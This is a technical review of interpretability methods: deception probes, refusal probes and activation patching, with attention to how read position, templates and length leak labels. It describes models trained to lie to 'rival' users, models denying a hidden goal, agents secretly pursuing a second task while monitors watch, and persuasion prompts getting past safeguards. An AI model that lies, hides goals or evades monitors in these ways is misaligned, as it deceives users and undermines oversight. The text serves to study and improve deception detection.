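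But a high score within one dataset doesn't show that the probe detects lying. The dataset comes from Liars' Bench, where Torrielli and colleagues found that chat structure alone predicted well which tokens had explanations that mentioned lying. Natarajan and colleagues got AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets with probes trained on the dataset itself, while the default Apollo-style probe averaged 0.689. Some of that advantage could come from format differences that hold only within a dataset.

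### Perfect aliasing

A probe can also score far below chance on lies when text, template and read position are controlled. Jayabahu shows how this can happen with a small game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings are redrawn for each prompt so that the letter itself doesn't reveal the bit. The probe reads the position where the model predicts its answer.

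| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only where the model is expected to be honest, which here means with allies. The problem then arises as follows:

1. The true bit and the prescribed answer are equal in every training example.
2. Training on "true bit" and training on "prescribed answer" therefore use the same activations and the same labels, and produce the same probe.
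3. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. If the probe's AUROC is *A* for the true bit, it is exactly 1 − *A* for the prescribed answer.
4. A score near zero may then mean that the probe tracks the prescribed answer almost perfectly. It doesn't show that the activations have lost the truth.

Jayabahu calls the complete agreement in the first step perfect aliasing. Neither more training data of the same kind nor a held-out test with allies can distinguish the two interpretations, because both predict the same results in these cases.

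To test this, Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained on trials with allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on trials with rivals, across three training runs of the model. Probes trained on both kinds of trial, always with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still recover the true bit.

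On four reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.53 to 0.59. It would have been −1 if the second probe were the first with its sign reversed. When allies and rivals are mixed, the true bit depends on the product of the prescribed answer and the user's role, so a linear probe given only those two variables could not compute it, as with disc color in Othello-GPT. The activation must therefore contain more than those two variables. Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's scores on held-out ally trials, which would show whether one direction works for both roles.

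The inversion also depends on where the probe reads. In one training run, the ally-trained probe ranked the true bit perfectly at earlier layers, but its AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26 and zero from layer 29 to the final layer, 42. In a simpler version of the game, with a reward-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the probe inverted at the last prompt token but worked two tokens earlier. Such offsets are hard to compare between models because chat templates differ in length, and the token two positions earlier can be of a different kind.

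Perfect aliasing can lead to an inversion, but it doesn't have to. Two models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the true bit, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. The models' answers to rivals were false about half the time, which looks like partial deception unless the researcher breaks the rate down by the true bit.

### The overlap between an instruction and a lie

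The Apollo probe has a related ambiguity. Its label is whether the instruction was dishonest, but what a monitor needs to know is whether the model is lying. Suppose a researcher runs each case where the dishonest instruction calls for a lie once under each instruction, and lets the model write its own replies. If the model lies at rate *d*_honest under the honest instruction and *d*_dishonest under the dishonest one, the two labels agree in a fraction

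γ = ½ [(1 − *d*_honest) + *d*_dishonest]

of cases. In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the dishonest one, so the labels agreed in 78.5% of cases. A researcher could use the rest to check which label a probe follows. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so γ was 1 and no such cases existed.

Apollo's training replies contain no lies, because the researchers inserted only true statements. Jayabahu imitated this in the game with inserted replies that never mention the bit and so can't misstate it. Probes still identified the instruction with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.95 on new episodes and new wordings. A high score on held-out data of this kind is therefore not evidence that a probe detects lies. For the Apollo probe, that evidence has to come from its transfer to real deception, where text and format can differ between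 the classes.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often compare prompts or stages of training by fitting a new probe to each, but Jayabahu found that the refitting itself can create differences between them. The test used 15 wordings of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. A single probe, fitted on one wording and then frozen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. Probes fitted separately to each wording's ally trials had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, which alone would suggest that some wordings made the model hide the truth.

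For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials, though both had been 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. The activations were identical, so the difference came entirely from the probes. The model's lying rate doesn't explain the spread in refitted scores, because two wordings with lying rates of about 80% gave scores of 0.998 and 0.080. The instructions ranged from 159 to 392 characters, so the read position also changed with the wording, and Jayabahu doesn't attribute the differences in activations to wording alone.

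Frozen probes sometimes do worse than refitted ones. In a harder version of the game, the model has to work out the bit from a comparison between two quantities described in the prompt. Probes fitted on the original game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on one model, while probes refitted on the harder game reached 1.000 by layer 24.

Jayabahu regards the stated bit as the most important limitation, because the prompt contains the answer and the mixed probe may be reading a retained copy of it. The harder version gives some evidence against this. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. But the models in the harder version lied to rivals only some of the time, so that version doesn't reproduce the main result.

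Mixed training also used about twice as many examples, with no comparison at equal size. It requires labeled examples of the model deceiving, which nobody has for a model whose deception hasn't been detected. The score of 1.000 also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the below-chance scores in other studies, which used longer replies and different labels.

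### The same denial from two models

Some deception probes work when the text doesn't reveal whether an example is deceptive. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of 163,016 transcripts, split equally between honest and deceptive examples and controlled for length and number of messages. Many of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?"

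| First reply | Answer to the follow-up | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | Yes | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

If the four kinds are equally common, neither the final word nor the honesty of the first reply predicts the label on its own. A probe has to use the relation between them, so it can't succeed just by detecting a dishonest persona or the word "No".

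In the most demanding test, two specially trained models deny having a hidden goal that only one of them has. The transcripts have the same structure and leave out the models' reasoning. A probe that uses many tokens and layers separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, a result that length, template and wording can't explain. At a threshold set on other data, the probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

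The two models have different weights, however, and some difference unrelated to lying might have shifted all of one model's scores. The probe couldn't have learned to tell the models apart, because its training data contained neither model's denials, but with only one pair of models, a chance shift could still make the probe appear to detect lying. This is less likely because Hollinsworth and colleagues often score a transcript by the difference between the probe's outputs for "Yes" and "No" as the final answer, which cancels any constant shift. Their AUROCs of up to 0.997 for telling a model's true hidden goal from other goals also make it less likely.

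They also tested agents that received secret instructions to pursue a second task. Their probes detected the resulting actions with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The honest runs had no secret instruction, so part of the probes' score could come from detecting the instruction. But the negative examples also included steps before the agent began the second task, and a probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged those too.

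## Refusal probes read before and after the end of the user's message

A refusal probe is meant to predict from a prompt's activations whether a chat model will refuse the request. Researchers usually read the activations at either the last token of the request or one of the template tokens between the request and the reply. In the transcript about Connecticut, the request ends at position 10 and the template tokens are at positions 11 to 15. The activations at all of these positions can depend on the whole request, so any difference between them must come from something else, such as which token is at that position or what the model has to predict next.

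### Averages over two sets of requests

The usual method dates from 2024, when its developers tested it on 13 open chat models. It takes a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and computes the mean activation of each set at the same template token after the request. The refusal direction is the difference between the two means, scaled to length one:

r = (m_harmful − m_harmless) / ‖m_harmful − m_harmless‖.

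The projection *r·h* then scores a new activation *h*. Zhong and Li (2026) use a typical version in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They put 450 harmful requests from AdvBench and 450 ordinary ones from Alpaca into the same template with the same system message, and read the activation at the last token.

The subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets. In this design, nearly every harmful request is also refused and comes from AdvBench, so the direction could reflect harmfulness, refusal or a dataset's writing style. If one collection has longer requests, the direction also reflects length. This is close to the perfect aliasing in Jayabahu's game, and more data from the same two collections can't separate these factors.

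A direction can also be very stable without representing refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions at one layer and one token. The directions from 100 small random samples of refused harmful and answered harmless requests had an average cosine of 0.96 with a reference direction. The direction between refused and answered *harmless* requests had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the same reference.

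The cosine of 0.10 can be interpreted by assuming that activations contain two separate vectors, though this assumption is too simple. Suppose that refusal adds one fixed vector to the activation, and that harmfulness, together with everything that accompanies it in the data, adds another at right angles to the first. The usual contrast then contains both vectors, and the harmless-only contrast contains just the refusal vector. A cosine of 0.10 between the two contrasts would mean that the refusal vector is only about a tenth as long as the other one, so the usual "refusal direction" would contain very little refusal. But the contrast between refused and answered *harmful* requests should then give the same direction as the harmless-only contrast, and these two directions had different cosines with another reference direction, 0.68 and 0.39. The language model may refuse harmless requests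 through a partly different mechanism, or the groups may differ in wording.

The leak is much cruder when a probe reads the reply. Researchers often identify refusals by searching the reply for stock phrases. Zhong and Li's keyword detector, for example, checks the first 500 characters for phrases such as "I can't" and "I'm sorry". A probe that reads a token after such a phrase can recover the label from the words that defined it. As with "Yes" and "No" in the flattery example, the first reply token may be enough. *HARC* (2026) computes harmfulness and refusal directions at reply tokens as well as prompt tokens, because a model might still recognize harm after it has begun to comply. This is reasonable to investigate, but a direction from reply tokens needs to be compared with a classifier given the reply's text.

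### Requests that the model misjudges

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by adding harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They found the centers of two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. Then they measured which center the activations for the added requests were closer to.

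| Exceptions | At the last request token | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the model answered | closer to refused harmful | closer to answered harmless |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | closer to answered harmless | closer to refused harmful |

The exceptions therefore group by harmfulness at the last request token and by the model's behavior at the last template token. Zhao and colleagues also examined the other template tokens and the last few request tokens, but only the last request token showed the harmfulness pattern in all the models.

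The template token is the same in every prompt, so its identity can't leak the label. The dataset's style is unlikely to explain the result at this token, because it would presumably keep the answered harmful requests close to the refused harmful ones. Wording is harder to rule out. The model may have answered some harmful requests because they sounded innocent and refused some harmless ones because they sounded alarming. An activation that tracked how harmful a request sounds would then produce the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues raise a related objection themselves, that the model may misjudge harmfulness at this token.

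At the last request token, the harmfulness pattern has more alternative explanations. If the refused and answered harmful requests come from the same collections, a direction that tracked the collection would also group them together. The final token varies too, so if one collection's requests usually end in a period and the other's don't, a probe could use that difference. Rerunning the analysis with the same punctuation mark at the end of every request would be an easy way to test for the punctuation effect.

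An intervention provides better evidence for two separate directions. Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". They then added one of the two directions to the activations.

| Request | Normal answer | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly | No |
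| Harmful | Certainly | not applicable | No |

The second row, from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, shows that the refusal direction has an effect, which the "No" in the first row can't show by itself. The refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that represented harmfulness should have left "Certainly" in place. A direction that encoded only length or dataset would be unlikely to reverse the model's answer about harm, so the harmfulness direction very probably contains some information about harmfulness. The refusal direction may be shallower. Zhao and colleagues confirmed to a reader that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of answering "No", which is different from declining to answer.

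The intervention doesn't show how much of a classifier's score comes from harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier, Latent Guard, from the clusters. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's safeguards, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. All of those requests were harmful, so the accuracy is a hit rate and doesn't measure how often Latent Guard would flag harmless requests written in the same long, persuasive style.

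### Low cosines between the two positions

Several papers measure the cosine between the directions at the two positions. Zhao and colleagues report about 0.1 for Llama 2. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) takes the maximum over the request's content tokens instead of reading its last token. On four models, the average angle between the resulting harm direction and the last-token refusal direction was 73 or 75 degrees, depending on the layer, a cosine of about 0.3.

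Both papers treat the directions as distinct, but a cosine of 0.1 is hard to interpret because the cosine expected by chance depends on how many dimensions the activations vary along. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and against that baseline 0.1 shows a clear relationship. However, activations at the template token vary along only a few directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) estimates the effective number at between 8.6 and 14.7 on four more recent models. Random directions confined to 10 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.32, which would make 0.1 unremarkable. Neither baseline fits exactly, because the harm direction comes from a different token, where activations vary along many more directions.

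The constant template probably helps to explain this narrowness, because activations at its tokens differ only in what attention has brought in from earlier tokens. Reblitz-Richardson argues that moral content can be read at content tokens and the refusal decision at the control token, but that no position is suitable for comparing both. On this view, the architecture itself makes a near-zero cosine between the two directions more likely.

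Two directions can have a low cosine even when both are read at the same token. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* got 0.10 at a single token by changing the set of requests. The fitting method also affects the angle. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, computed two directions from the same activations and labels, one as a difference of means and one with logistic regression, and they were 63 degrees apart. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* changes both the fitting method and the read position, so the angle it reports can't be attributed to position alone.

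A more informative experiment would use Zhao and colleagues' four groups of requests to train a harmfulness probe and a refusal probe at each of the two tokens, then report all four scores on held-out requests. If the tokens specialize, the harmfulness probe should score higher at one token and the refusal probe at the other.

### When the last prompt token takes the lead

Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, trained probes to predict whether a model would refuse, using 256 requests from four safety benchmarks. At every layer, they compared probes read at the end of the user's turn with probes read at the last prompt token. They kept all variants of a request on the same side of each train-test split.

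In the early and middle layers, probes at the two positions performed about equally well, with those at the end of the user's turn slightly better. Probes at the last prompt token performed better at every layer from layer 15 onward in Llama-3.1-8B and from layer 18 onward in Qwen3-8B, and the gap grew with depth. The table gives AUROCs at the layers Miao and colleagues selected.

| Model | Layer | End of the user's turn | Last prompt token |
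|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 0.981 | 0.990 |

The statistical test supports a positive difference on both models, but the comparison favors the last prompt token because Miao and colleagues chose the layers where that token did best. The end of the user's turn may do better at other layers.

The growing lead probably reflects what the model predicts at each position. Fixed template text follows the user's message, so the late layers at the end of the message don't need information about the reply. At the last prompt token, they predict the reply's first word, which may be "Sorry". Tuomi found the same kind of shift between "Japan" and "is". This difference in what the model predicts could also explain a result in *HARC*, where the cosine between the harmfulness direction at the last request token and the refusal direction at the template peaked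 near layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and fell in layers 20 to 28.

If the probe at the last prompt token is mostly reading the first word of the reply, then the model's own output is the natural baseline. Miao and colleagues define a suitable score for another purpose:

M = log Σ exp(g_t) over refusal tokens − log Σ exp(g_t) over compliance tokens,

where g_t is the model's raw score for starting its reply with token *t*. It needs no training. An AUROC for M beside the probe's 0.998 would show whether the probe adds anything to what the model is already about to output.

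Harmfulness also predicts refusal very well on these requests. On the other half of the data, Llama refused all the harmful requests and 17% of the harmless ones, while Qwen refused 98% and 6%. If the training half has the same rates, a classifier given only whether each request is harmful would predict refusal with an AUROC of 0.93 on Llama and 0.96 on Qwen. The probes score higher at both positions, so the activations at the end of the user's turn seem to encode more than whether a request is harmful. They may also encode how alarming it sounds, which could explain the higher scores, since the harmless requests that sound alarming are probably the ones the models refuse.

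The fixed template doesn't remove differences in request length or wording from this comparison. A leak from either would raise the scores at both positions, so the 0.01 difference between them is little help in estimating how much of either score comes from the leak. A position-only baseline on the same split would test for a length leak, but testing for a wording leak requires a classifier that takes the text as input.

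### Text-only classifiers on the same requests

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* makes this comparison for probes that detect unsafe requests. It trains them on XSTest, which contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The probes use the average activation over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, with no chat template. The best text-only classifier uses sequences of three to five characters.

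The first test holds out whole types of XSTest prompts. The second trains the classifiers on XSTest and tests them on separating toxic prompts from harmless but alarming ones in OR-Bench, another benchmark. The table gives AUROCs.

| Classifier | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
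| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

Prompt length alone scored 0.508 on XSTest, so length can hardly explain the probes' scores there. The probes also clearly beat the text classifier on XSTest. On OR-Bench, their advantage over it fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the confidence intervals overlapped for Llama.

The errors suggest that the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming ones, and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. A researcher who tested only on toxic prompts and Alpaca, as in the usual two-source design, would have missed this weakness almost entirely. Thresholds also didn't carry over between datasets, since one that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench ones.

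Even the large advantage on XSTest doesn't prove that the probes detect more than wording. The text classifier was trained on at most 450 prompts, so it has no information about words that don't resemble any in its training data. Leung's layer-0 probe overcame that limit with embeddings alone, so a probe on averaged embeddings would be a stronger text-only baseline. The study discards the embedding layer, however.

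The paper also cites a less favorable result by Cheng Wang and colleagues, in which simple word-count classifiers detected malicious requests as well as probes did, and both failed on new kinds of data. The two results are compatible because the probes' advantage depends on whether the words in the test set reveal the label.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model may also refuse because it doesn't know the answer. Kazei tested whether it can be predicted from the last prompt token if a small model is about to refuse for this reason or confabulate (give a confident wrong answer). Some of the 784 factual questions are about events after the model's training data ends.

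On Qwen3-1.7B, the model refused 147 questions and answered 402 incorrectly. All of the refusals and 246 of the wrong answers were on questions about events after the cutoff. Predicting refusal only from whether a question falls after the cutoff would therefore give an AUROC of 0.69. The probe scored 0.944, but the questions may contain other cues. Nearly every post-cutoff question names a year, and 330 of the 488 come from files that Kazei wrote to elicit refusals.

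Kazei therefore compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that had no access to activations. These baselines used the words of the question, simple features such as its length and year, its subject area, and its expected difficulty. The probe beat the best baseline by 7.4 percentage points of accuracy on Qwen, 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama difference is too small to count as evidence, because it lies within the variation between test splits. The probe also has a slight advantage even without any signal, because it is the best across all layers, while the baseline is the best of only four. On two other question sets, however, the refusal probe for Llama beat the baselines by 18 to 25 points.

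The Qwen probe did best at the final layer, one step before the model scores possible first words of the reply. Qwen's refusals typically begin with "As". When Kazei pushed the activation in the direction of refusal, most wrong answers changed to begin this way, but only about a third became complete refusals. Forcing the same opening without changing any activation produced complete refusals at the same rate. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply starts, and the probe's success is weak evidence that the model has assessed its own knowledge.

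*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety at the last prompt token, using 213 matched sets of four prompts (one for each kind of refusal and a control for each). If shared template text made the two refusals look alike, it should do the same for the two controls. At every layer, the controls were more similar to each other than the refusals were, so the template can't explain a resemblance specific to refusals. But if the refused prompts of both kinds were longer than their controls, length could still create a common direction, and this check would not detect it.

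## Activation patching and the choice of site

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output, so it is a natural next step when a researcher suspects that a probe relies on position or format. But the researcher also has to choose which layer and token to patch, and at some sites the patch will succeed regardless of what the model has computed.

### What a patching score means

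*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the method with the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, but the activation at one site comes from the Eiffel Tower run.

In this example, the logit difference (LD) is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". The normalized score is the recovery percentage from the language-switching example, written as a fraction, so 0 means that the patch had no effect and 1 means that it fully restored the clean preference. A score of 0.5 is weak evidence that the patch transferred anything about the Eiffel Tower, because a patch that only erases information about the Colosseum can produce the same score. If LD is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, a patch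 that leaves the model with no preference between the two cities gives an LD of 0 and a score of 0.5.

### Sites that succeed by construction

Suppose the two prompts have equal length and differ in a single token. Some scores then follow from the architecture alone.

| Patching site | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any token before the changed one, any layer | 0 | Attention is causal, so both runs have the same activation there |
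| Changed token, layer 0 | 1 | The patch undoes the only difference between the inputs |
| Any other token, layer 0 | 0 | Both runs have the same embedding there |
| Last token, final layer | 1 | The model computes its answer from this vector alone |
| Any other token, final layer | 0 | No later layer reads it |

When patches replace the whole residual stream, every map of patching scores starts at the changed token and ends at the last token. Full recovery at the last token of the final layer does not show where the model computes the output, because the patched vector already contains it. The scores between these two points show when the difference between the prompts leaves the changed token and which other tokens carry it on the way. Maps made by patching a single attention head need not follow this pattern.

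Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a ten-layer model on number sequences, corrupted some of the numbers and patched in clean activations. At the first layer, patching corrupted positions had about 20 times the effect of patching uncorrupted ones. By the fourth or fifth layer the pattern had reversed, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the position that predicts the next number. They interpret this as a two-phase process by which the model recovers from damaged input. But the first-layer and late-layer results would also appear in a model that recovered nothing. The reversal in the middle layers is more informative. It persisted when they left out the prediction position, so some of the information must pass through other uncorrupted tokens.

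### From a drug name to the answer

*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models guess what a drug does from the ending of its name. A clean prompt asks about an invented drug with a real ending, such as "dimicillin", and the corrupted prompt replaces the ending with a meaningless one, as in "dimiglimto". The model chooses among four options. The table shows how much patching raised the probability of the option that matches the real ending in Meditron3, a medical model.

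| Token | Layer with the largest effect | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| First name token | 1 | 0.004 |
| Middle name tokens | 0 | 0.023 |
| Second-to-last name token | 3 | 0.086 |
| Last name token | 4 | 0.176 |
| Tokens of the matching option | 19 | 0.019 |
| Last prompt token | 25 | 0.273 |

The largest effect, 0.273, is the least informative, because patching the last prompt token must restore the clean output by the final layer. It still gives a scale for the other effects. The effects are raw changes in probability, so full recovery equals the average gap between the clean and corrupted runs, not 1. If the sweep included the final layer's output, that gap can't exceed 0.273, so patching the last name token at layer 4 recovers at least 65% of it.

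An effect of that size at layer 4 isn't guaranteed. The effect peaks there rather than at layer 0, which suggests that the first layers combine the pieces of the ending at the name's last token. This fits what Feucht and colleagues found for names such as "Star Wars". In two other models, Mo and colleagues also patched from names with a real beginning and a meaningless ending. The effects at the same positions were much weaker, so merely overwriting those tokens can't explain the result.

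### The changed token determines what patching can trace

Patching detects only information that differs between the two prompts. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts both ask for a location, so patching between them can't show where the model processes that request. Tuomi's prompts about the capital and the currency of Japan differ in the kind of fact but share the country, so patching between them can't show where the model processes the country.

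The method of corruption also matters, as Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 on GPT-2 models. They compared adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject (here the landmark), as earlier work had done, with replacing the subject by another of equal length. When they patched MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16. Across their settings, the peak with replacement hardly stood out, and the peak with noise was two to five times as high.

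In another task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John". Replacing it with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, so patching traces how the model works out which name occurred twice, but not how it stores the two names, because both prompts contain them. Noise and replacement flagged different attention heads for this task, and with noise, one head that normally helps seemed to hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur on real text, and recommend replacement.

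### Copying the number before the answer marker

A large patching effect can also show where a model copies its answer from rather than where it computed the answer. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) gave small models a finished solution to a math problem, followed by a marker that prompts them to state the answer. When Liu inserted a sentence with a wrong number just before the marker, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B copied that number 87% to 95% of the time.

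When the models did this, they did not use information that could have helped them. Qwen was right 7.6% of the time when every step was correct but a wrong number replaced the answer, and 39.9% of the time when Liu cut the solution off before the answer first appeared. If a researcher patched between two solutions that differ only in the last number, the effect at that number would be very large. The effect at the earlier steps would be exactly zero because those steps are identical, but this could look like proof that the model doesn't use its reasoning.

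Position explains only part of the copying, because the models also respond to text that presents the number as an answer. When a bare number came before the marker instead, the copying rate fell to 45% for Qwen and 26% for Llama. Gemma-2-2B copied wrong numbers only 12% to 19% of the time on the problems where Liu could test it, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters usually did not copy them either.

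Liu also patched between solutions with their steps in the original order and in shuffled order. Restoring the outputs of 20 of Qwen's 336 attention heads recovered 61% of the accuracy lost to shuffling. These heads may only locate the answer, since keeping the answer step at the end while shuffling the rest recovered 99% of the lost accuracy.

### Prompts of different lengths

Counting each word as one token, the Eiffel Tower prompt has five tokens and the Colosseum prompt has four. The fourth token is "is" in the first prompt and "in" in the second. If a researcher copies the fourth token's final-layer vector from the first prompt into the second, the model will output "in", the word that follows "is", instead of "Paris". Patching at the final layer would guarantee "Paris" if the researcher matched the last token of each prompt instead of the index.

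Patching the last token into the last token solves this problem, but the saved activation moves from index 5 to index 4 and carries any information about its old position with it. If the clean prompts are always longer than the corrupted ones, every patch transfers a difference in length along with the content, which is the same leak that affects probes. Researchers align the prompts in three main ways.

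| Remedy | Where patching is possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only pairs of equal length | Every token | Loses data, and the remaining pairs may be unusual |
| Pad each segment to equal length | Tokens with a counterpart in both prompts | The model processes text that it didn't write |
| Map positions between section markers | Every token, but exactly only at the markers | Patches between markers mix different words and indices |

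Mo and colleagues used the first remedy, keeping only sets of prompts in which the names all had the same number of tokens and so did the full prompts. They also required the real drug name to raise the probability of the right option by more than 0.1. Together, these filters left 168 sets covering 56 of about 650 endings. Requiring equal token counts can also exclude whole kinds of corruption. Garg and Beck damaged prompts for pretrained models in four ways but could use patching only on prompts with replaced or misspelled words. Deleting words was among the most harmful of the four, but their patching results don't cover it.

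*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used padding on distilled DeepSeek R1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In one pair of questions, the first asks whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and the second asks the same about a hexagon. The models' reasoning differs in length between the two, so the researchers padded the reasoning and answer segments and inserted a standard concluding phrase at the same position for both questions. They could then patch only that phrase and a few tokens at the end of the answer segment.

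Patching the token in the phrase that determines the answer gave normalized scores of up to about 0.5. In later layers, the effect moved to the tokens just before the final answer. Zhang and colleagues call the patch highly effective in flipping the answer, but a score of 0.5 may mean only that the model lost its preference. The phrase also states the answer, so an effect in the early layers follows from the text itself. The effect was stronger when the phrase used the same formatting tag as the final answer, which suggests the kind of copying Liu describes.

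A researcher can map positions between section markers by first matching tokens that occur in every prompt, such as the marker that closes the user's turn. A token one third of the way through one user message then corresponds to the token one third of the way through the other. This method keeps all the data and can show which section of a prompt matters. It reveals little about single words, because the mapping may pair a noun with a comma. The matched markers can also have different indices. Patching between prompts that have different lengths but the same answer would give an estimate of how much the length difference contributes to the measured effect.

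### Tasks spread over many tokens

A patch can fail at a site where a probe succeeds. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B prompts with five worked examples of a task, such as turning "cat" into "CAT", followed by a new input. From layer 4 on, a probe at the last token of the examples identified with 100% accuracy which of eight tasks the prompt contained. But replacing the activation at that token with the average from another task's prompts never made the model perform the other task at any of the 28 layers.

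Replacing many activations at once worked better. For the most thoroughly tested pair of tasks, replacing the layer 8 activations at all output tokens in the examples made the model switch tasks 94% of the time, while replacing those at all input tokens never did. Nearly every output token had to be patched. Across three pairs that transferred well, patching 10 of about 19 output tokens made the model switch only 10% of the time. A failed patch at one token is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use that kind of information, because other tokens may supply it too.

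Cheng and Zhang claim that no single position works, but they did not test the final prompt token. At the final layer, patching that token with an activation from a prompt with the other task and the same input would have to succeed. Their conclusion that the model stores the task at layer 8 is also uncertain. At layer 0, replacing all the example tokens produced a switch only 5% of the time. The same patch with activations from a single prompt of matching length would be almost equivalent to swapping the examples in the text, so it should nearly always work. The rate was probably low because they averaged activations over ten prompts, which blurs the individual words.

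Most pairs of tasks transferred poorly, and mean transfer across all 56 pairs was 16.7%. At least one success may be spurious. Transfer from writing in capitals to doubling numbers was 100%, but capitalizing a number leaves it unchanged, so a model that only copied its input would count as having switched tasks.

Differences in length also complicate the results. The task of repeating a word twice transferred perfectly to prompts that also had two repetitions, but never to prompts with three or four. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model encodes how many tokens to output. But token positions don't line up between prompts with different numbers of output tokens, and patches could fail from this misalignment alone. Misalignment can't explain all of the failures, since patches also failed between the answers "5" and "five", which are probably one token each.

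### Using patching to choose where to probe for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used patching to choose a read position before they trained any probes. Their prompt gives two labeled examples and then the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The clean version says "Toronto", which makes the statement true. They patched every token and layer of LLaMA-2-13B and measured the difference in log probability between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Three groups of activations had large effects:

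- the changed city name,
- the last word of the statement and the period after it,
- the last prompt token, from which the model's output layer already produced words like "true".

The two sites where patching has to succeed are in the first and third groups. Marks and Tegmark chose the second group and trained their probes on layer 15 activations at the period. The period also has the advantage of being the same token in every statement. When they used activations at the country name instead, these sometimes clustered by country, regardless of whether the statement was true.

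Activation patching is a better way to choose a site than comparing probe scores, because a score can be high at a token the model never uses. It also protects the choice reasonably well against leaks through length or template, provided that "Chicago" and "Toronto" have the same number of tokens. But the probe then trains on a whole dataset, where true and false statements may still differ in length or wording, so it needs its own position-only baseline. The statements used for probing also lack the labeled examples used in patching, which may change what the model computes at the period.

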